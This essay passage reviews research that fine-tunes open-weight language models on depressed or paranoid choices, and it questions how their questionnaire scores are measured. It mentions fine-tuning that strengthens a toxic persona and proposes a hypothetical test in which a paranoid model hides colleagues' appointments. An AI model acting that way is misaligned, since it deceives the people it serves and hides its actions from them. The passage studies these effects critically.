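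Another 2025 study, *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, looked for something like a disorder among a model's internal states. According to Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, the study used interpretability methods and argued that causal networks of symptoms may arise spontaneously in pretrained models. The idea comes from a theory that a disorder is a set of symptoms that sustain one another, with no single disease behind them. For example, sleeplessness causes tiredness, tiredness causes worry, and worry prevents sleep. The theory suits machines because it does not require a damaged organ.

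But a language model needs connections of this kind to write about people. A psychiatrist who hears that a patient can't sleep thinks of tiredness and worry without becoming tired or worried herself. Similarly, if a model's representation of sadness activates its representation of guilt, the connection may be part of its knowledge of depression. It would look more like a disorder if the representations kept each other active when the text had nothing to do with sadness, and if they interfered with unrelated work.

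### Training a model to make depressed choices

Milano and Marocco deliberately tried to create a lasting distortion. They used a language model to write 1,000 everyday scenarios based on psychiatric criteria for depression and another 1,000 for paranoia. Each offered four responses, two healthy and two unhealthy. In one scenario a neighbour looks at your house, and the paranoid response is to close the blinds because you think he is monitoring you. The researchers fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B, to answer every scenario with only the number of an unhealthy response, and trained comparison models to pick healthy ones.

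They then gave the models questionnaires that clinicians use with people. The table shows the average probability that versions of Qwen assigned to answers indicating depression or paranoia.

| Responses chosen in training | Depression questionnaire | Paranoia questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressed | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Negative, but not based on psychiatric criteria | 0.82 | 0.66 |

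Training on general negativity produced almost as high a depression score as training on depression. The paranoia scores are better evidence for a specific pattern, because they stayed low in the depressed model but not in the negative one.

The questionnaires flatter the result in two ways. They ask the model to choose a numbered answer, which is what it had practised, so a habit of picking the gloomiest option would produce a high score with no wider change. The researchers also counted only the permitted answers. If $z_i$ is the model's score for answer $i$, $V$ is the set of permitted answers and $D$ is the set of those that indicate the disorder, the measure is

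$$P = \frac{\sum_{i \in D} e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in V} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model would begin a refusal 95% of the time, give a severe answer 4% of the time and a mild one 1% of the time. The measure ignores the refusals and returns 0.8. Milano and Marocco chose it to avoid sampling the models' answers, and they note that it also bypasses refusals. They caution that no one has validated these questionnaires for machines.

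Sentence completion is a fairer test, because it does not resemble the training. After "I feel", the healthy version of Llama gave "grateful" a probability of 0.40. In the depressed version, the most probable words were "tired" (0.08), "sad" (0.05) and "nothing" (0.04). The researchers also measured how far the two versions' predictions diverged, using ten psychological openings and ten neutral ones, such as "The capital of France is". In Qwen, the average divergence was 1.10 for the psychological openings and 0.35 for the neutral ones. In Llama it was 0.88 and 0.50, so much of the change was unrelated to mood. Some of the contrast may also come from the healthy version, which had itself been trained to make cheerful choices.

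Milano and Marocco argue that their models did more than role-play. When they told the original Qwen to act paranoid, it interrupted itself to explain that it was an AI and to recommend professional help. The fine-tuned model had no such instruction and added no disclaimers. Asked whether people were trying to harm it, it wrote that its boss was giving it the silent treatment and that friends were spreading rumours.

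This persistence distinguishes the fine-tuned model from one that follows an instruction to play a role. But the answer describes the troubles of an imaginary employee, since a language model has no boss. The deluded people in Locke's examples are wrong about themselves and act on their mistake. The Qwen model may instead have acquired a suspicious character that it now plays by default, much as fine-tuning on insecure code strengthened the toxic persona feature in OpenAI's model. Milano and Marocco did not examine their models' internal activity, so they can't rule this out. They have shown that training on choices can produce a lasting simulation of a disorder.

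Researchers could run a harder test by putting the paranoid model in charge of something real, such as an office calendar. If it treated a cancelled meeting as part of a plot against it, hid appointments from colleagues, and continued to do so after reading an ordinary explanation for the cancellation, its suspicion would at least concern its own situation. Researchers could then suppress any features that represent suspicious characters. If the model stopped writing hostile sentences but still hid appointments, it would be harder to attribute the suspicion only to a character in a text.
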